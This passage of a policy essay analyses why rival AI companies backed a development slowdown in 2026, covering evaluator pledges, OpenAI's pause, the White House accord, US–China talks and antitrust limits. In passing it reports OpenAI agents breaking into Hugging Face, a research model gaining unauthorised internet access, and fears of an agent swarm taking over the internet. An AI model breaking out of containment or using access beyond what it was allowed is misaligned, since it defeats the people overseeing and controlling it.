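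Suppose groups of six people race, and a random draw puts either two or four people in each group into a pact to develop safely. In half the groups, members can break the pact freely. In the other half, a member who breaks it loses a deposit larger than they could gain by racing. Everyone can see how many members the pact has and whether they have deposits at stake.

| | Two members | Four members |
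|---|---|---|
| **Free to break the pact** | Few adherents, nothing binding | Many adherents, nothing binding |
| **Deposit at stake** | Few adherents, tightly bound | Many adherents, tightly bound |

The deposit restrains members by design, so the test is how often outsiders race. Their first move is the clearest measure, because their later moves also respond to what members have done. If the commitment claim is right, outsiders should race less when two members are bound than when two are free to leave, and adding more free members should change nothing. If the coalition claim is right, four free members should restrain outsiders more than two bound ones do. If only four bound members have any effect, neither claim is right on its own.

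The race would have to be an assurance game, because a selfish outsider in a prisoner's dilemma would race whatever the pact's members did. The rules should also remove the easy single dash that wins the prize in Domingos and Han's version, or outsiders might race in every group for that reason alone. Pact members should be drawn at random, because people who volunteer are probably already more cautious. A second round could let people choose whether to join, to test whether binding terms deter them.

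The experiment would need about 170 outsiders for each of the four combinations, and roughly 1,500 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in outsiders' racing from 56% to 41%. Domingos and Han paid each participant at most £7, so payments at that rate would total less than £11,000. Using AI agents would cost even less, but 1,500 copies of one model would not count as 1,500 independent players. The researchers would need many different models and would first have to check that each one could keep track of the race.

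## What brought rival companies to back a slowdown in 2026?

Nobody has run that experiment, but in 2026 the leaders of several rival companies publicly supported slower development. The order in which people acted gives some evidence about why. No law required any of the steps in this table.

| Date | Step | Who took on what | Carried out by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' statement | Nobody took on anything; it was a request to the US government | Only talks with China so far |
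| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic: lasting access for outside evaluators, whatever rivals did | Yes, from October |
| 20 September | OpenAI's pause | OpenAI: no training or testing of its most capable models, whatever rivals did | Yes, until 1 October |
| September, November | US–China talks | Both governments: a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, with no limits on AI | Announced |
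| 29 September | White House Accord | Six companies: safety controls and audits, with no legal force | In part |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic: a six-week delay in training, and a 14-day wait before new models help build others | Delay under way |
| 3 December | White House deadlines | The same six companies: safety teams and auditors by 31 December | Not yet due |

### The employees' statement and Amodei's first essay

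Anthropic had been moving toward support for a slowdown since at least June. On 10 June, Amodei was calling for the government to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By the end of the month, the company had also published an essay on AI that builds its own successors, which said "we expect that we would" slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic was predicting what it would do rather than committing to it, and nobody yet had a way to verify that other developers had slowed down or paused.

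In July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask their employers to slow down, and they promised nothing themselves. An earlier copy listed 1,171 signatories, and the number later reached 1,386.

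Unlike most people who signed the 2023 letter, these signatories worked at the companies that set the pace of AI development. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge can be enough to change behaviour in an assurance game.

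In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

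He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outsiders continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek terms with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

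Anthropic committed to taking the first step, letting outsiders watch it, immediately and on its own. The second step requires cooperation from its rivals and the third from governments, so in September Anthropic had not agreed to slow down.

Altman and Musk backed the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman went further than Musk, promising in his reply that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access, though he gave no date (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks.

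Anthropic kept its own pledge within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work and that it was also using the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR sent six people, and Anthropic gave them equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can make METR redact sensitive findings, but METR may disclose that it made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

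The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Both objections are sound if evaluators are supposed to enforce anything. They are weaker if evaluators only need to inform rivals, which is all an assurance game requires, but then the redactions become the bigger problem.

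### OpenAI's pause and the White House Accord

OpenAI had stopped some of its work before Amodei's essay appeared. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). A broader pause came after the essay. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

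For those eleven days OpenAI slowed down more than Anthropic had so far. But it set no condition for its rivals and didn't ask them to join. It was dealing with a fault in its own containment and resumed work afterwards.

On 29 September President Trump brought company leaders to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his administration's name for AI in general. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists the signatories as the chief executives of Nvidia, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They endorsed four layers of oversight:

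- internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and can block cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to run those controls
- an outside auditor to check that they work
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports

None of the four limits how fast a company develops AI, and Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start". The document refers vaguely to possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

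The companies later accepted deadlines. According to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that all six would set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor with far less access than METR's staff have at Anthropic, so OpenAI could meet it without keeping Altman's promise.

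### What the United States and China agreed

When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't show either government how fast the other is developing AI.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of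 America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

The talks have produced nothing that binds either country to hold back. Scher and colleagues sketched a gradual route towards a treaty that starts with a joint declaration and an exchange of information, and the two governments are somewhere near that stage.

### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November Amodei turned his plan into five proposals for American law: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. They have no legal force unless Congress enacts them. Under them, the government could block a model's release, or even a company's internal use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. States could pass stricter laws in most areas.

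The speed limit is the most specific of them. After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has pledged to try a 14-day wait, which it calls an experiment. The pledge, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models." Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during the wait.

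*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the six-week delay announced the same day applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. Johnson described it as a delay to a release. Anthropic used the time to shift staff to security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had separately held back one frontier model from full internal use. Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

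### Which explanation fits the order of events?

If a shared shock moved the companies, they should have changed course after the summer's incidents, with the worst-hit company acting first and none waiting for the others. OpenAI's behavior fits this explanation well. Its agents carried out the break-in, it paused some training 25 days before Amodei's essay, and its leaders were already discussing pacing. But Anthropic made its conditional offer in June, before the break-in, and the employees' statement doesn't mention the break-in. The shock could instead have been the acceleration of AI research, which people inside every company could see by June. That explanation fits the early dates better, but it would have fit almost any other dates too. Neither explanation accounts for why Altman and Musk spoke up on the same Saturday, or why everyone settled on outside evaluators as a remedy.

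One firm's commitment explains those details. If Anthropic's pledge was the cause, rivals should have quickly copied what it pledged. Altman did so within hours, and the accord included outside auditors 17 days later. The commitment can't explain support for slowing down, because Anthropic hadn't pledged to do that. Nor can it explain OpenAI's pauses, which didn't copy anything Anthropic had done. Amodei's second essay is a cleaner test, since the wait and the delay are real, if small, sacrifices. If the explanation is right, at least one rival should adopt a waiting period in the next few months.

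If pressure from signatories moved the companies, it should have grown as more people signed and been strongest on the companies whose staff signed. The statement came before the leaders' endorsements, and Amodei borrowed its name and linked to it. The signatories also had leverage, because a company can't easily replace its best researchers. But they never threatened to leave, they addressed the statement to the government, and no company slowed down in the weeks after they signed except OpenAI, which was dealing with a break-in. Since Amodei and other senior leaders were among the signatories, it's hard to say who was pressing whom.

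State backing came too late to explain why company leaders endorsed a slowdown in September. Companies that needed political cover would have waited for it, but Altman and Musk endorsed the slowdown two days before Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). Washington later brought in Nvidia and Meta and set dates for the audits by dropping the question of how fast to develop AI, which was the subject the leaders had agreed on.

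The most plausible account is that the summer's events made several leaders willing to slow down, the employees' statement helped each see that others were willing, and Amodei's essay gave them an occasion to say so. The endorsements arrived within hours, which suggests that these leaders were already close to backing a slowdown and that each endorsement prompted others. Little is needed to start such a cascade, so Anthropic's pledge may have mattered mainly because somebody had to speak first. However, this is a single case with no comparison group, so it is hard to rule out that the summer's events alone produced the endorsements.

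### What stands in the way of a joint slowdown?

**Competition law.** Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that American law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn agreements to limit output without considering the justification, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to limit output. The danger depends on the design:

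| Design | Legal risk | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Medium | One company's failed test still halts the others |
| The companies sign a pact | High | A court may refuse to hear the safety argument |

The kind of promise that works best in a prisoner's dilemma therefore carries the most antitrust risk. Commitment, notice to the others, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but Felstead points out that they also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Safety is an uncertain defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that lost could owe triple damages, and state prosecutors could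 sue even if federal ones chose not to. The cleanest remedy would be a statute requiring the pause, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. That helps to explain why Amodei has moved from asking companies to coordinate to drafting proposals for Congress, though Felstead thought such a statute was unlikely soon.

The Straits Times links pressure from investors to release models with the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 it recommends. Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before the second essay and had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before it. In September, Karpf had remarked that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the stock market listing. But Altman said that OpenAI would put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion in private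 funding, according to Basu.

All six signatories of the accord are American, so it does not cover Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a full halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports tighter controls on chips. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He wants the United States to pause at once to show China that it is serious, try hard for an agreement, and resume as slowly as possible if China insists on racing. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety research needs. The American lead and chip controls might nearly provide enough time if it needs a year or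 two, but no arrangement among American companies will be enough if it needs a decade.

Anthropic had a self-interested reason to back a slowdown. It was ahead when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and would benefit if a slowdown froze the companies' ranking. That can't fully explain the agreement, because Altman and Musk also agreed even though such a freeze would hurt them. All three might still gain from rules that smaller companies couldn't afford to follow. Self-interest can make restraint credible when a company benefits from it, as the leader can in Fudenberg and Koh's example, but a company acting in its own interest will also choose how much restraint is enough.

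The accord came 15 days after President Trump's "hoax" remark. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Two weeks later his task force announced the deadlines for auditors. These shifts give a company little basis for deciding whether to hold back now in the hope of a law that would hold back everyone.

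### Did development slow down?

No measure of progress shows a slowdown. METR found that AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and that finding covers October, the month after the first essay. On 18 November, Google DeepMind, whose chief executive had supported the call, released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI shelved a model planned for October after it fell short in alignment tests, but released a successor in November.

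Progress might have been faster still without the pauses, so the fair question is how much time they bought. Lifland estimated this with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. The figures are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the developer applies the wait to every new model from now on:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
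|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the run can then use whatever the researchers discover. Amodei's "very substantial" delay may reduce Anthropic's sales and somewhat weaken its position against its rivals, yet hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

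Häggström, a mathematician who wants development to stop altogether, compares the race to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. After the first essay he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but after the second he thought 85 was closer. A simple calculation supports his view that the slowdown would be small. If AI has doubled the speed of progress, a company that stopped all research for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. It would have to stop for half the year to return to its old pace.
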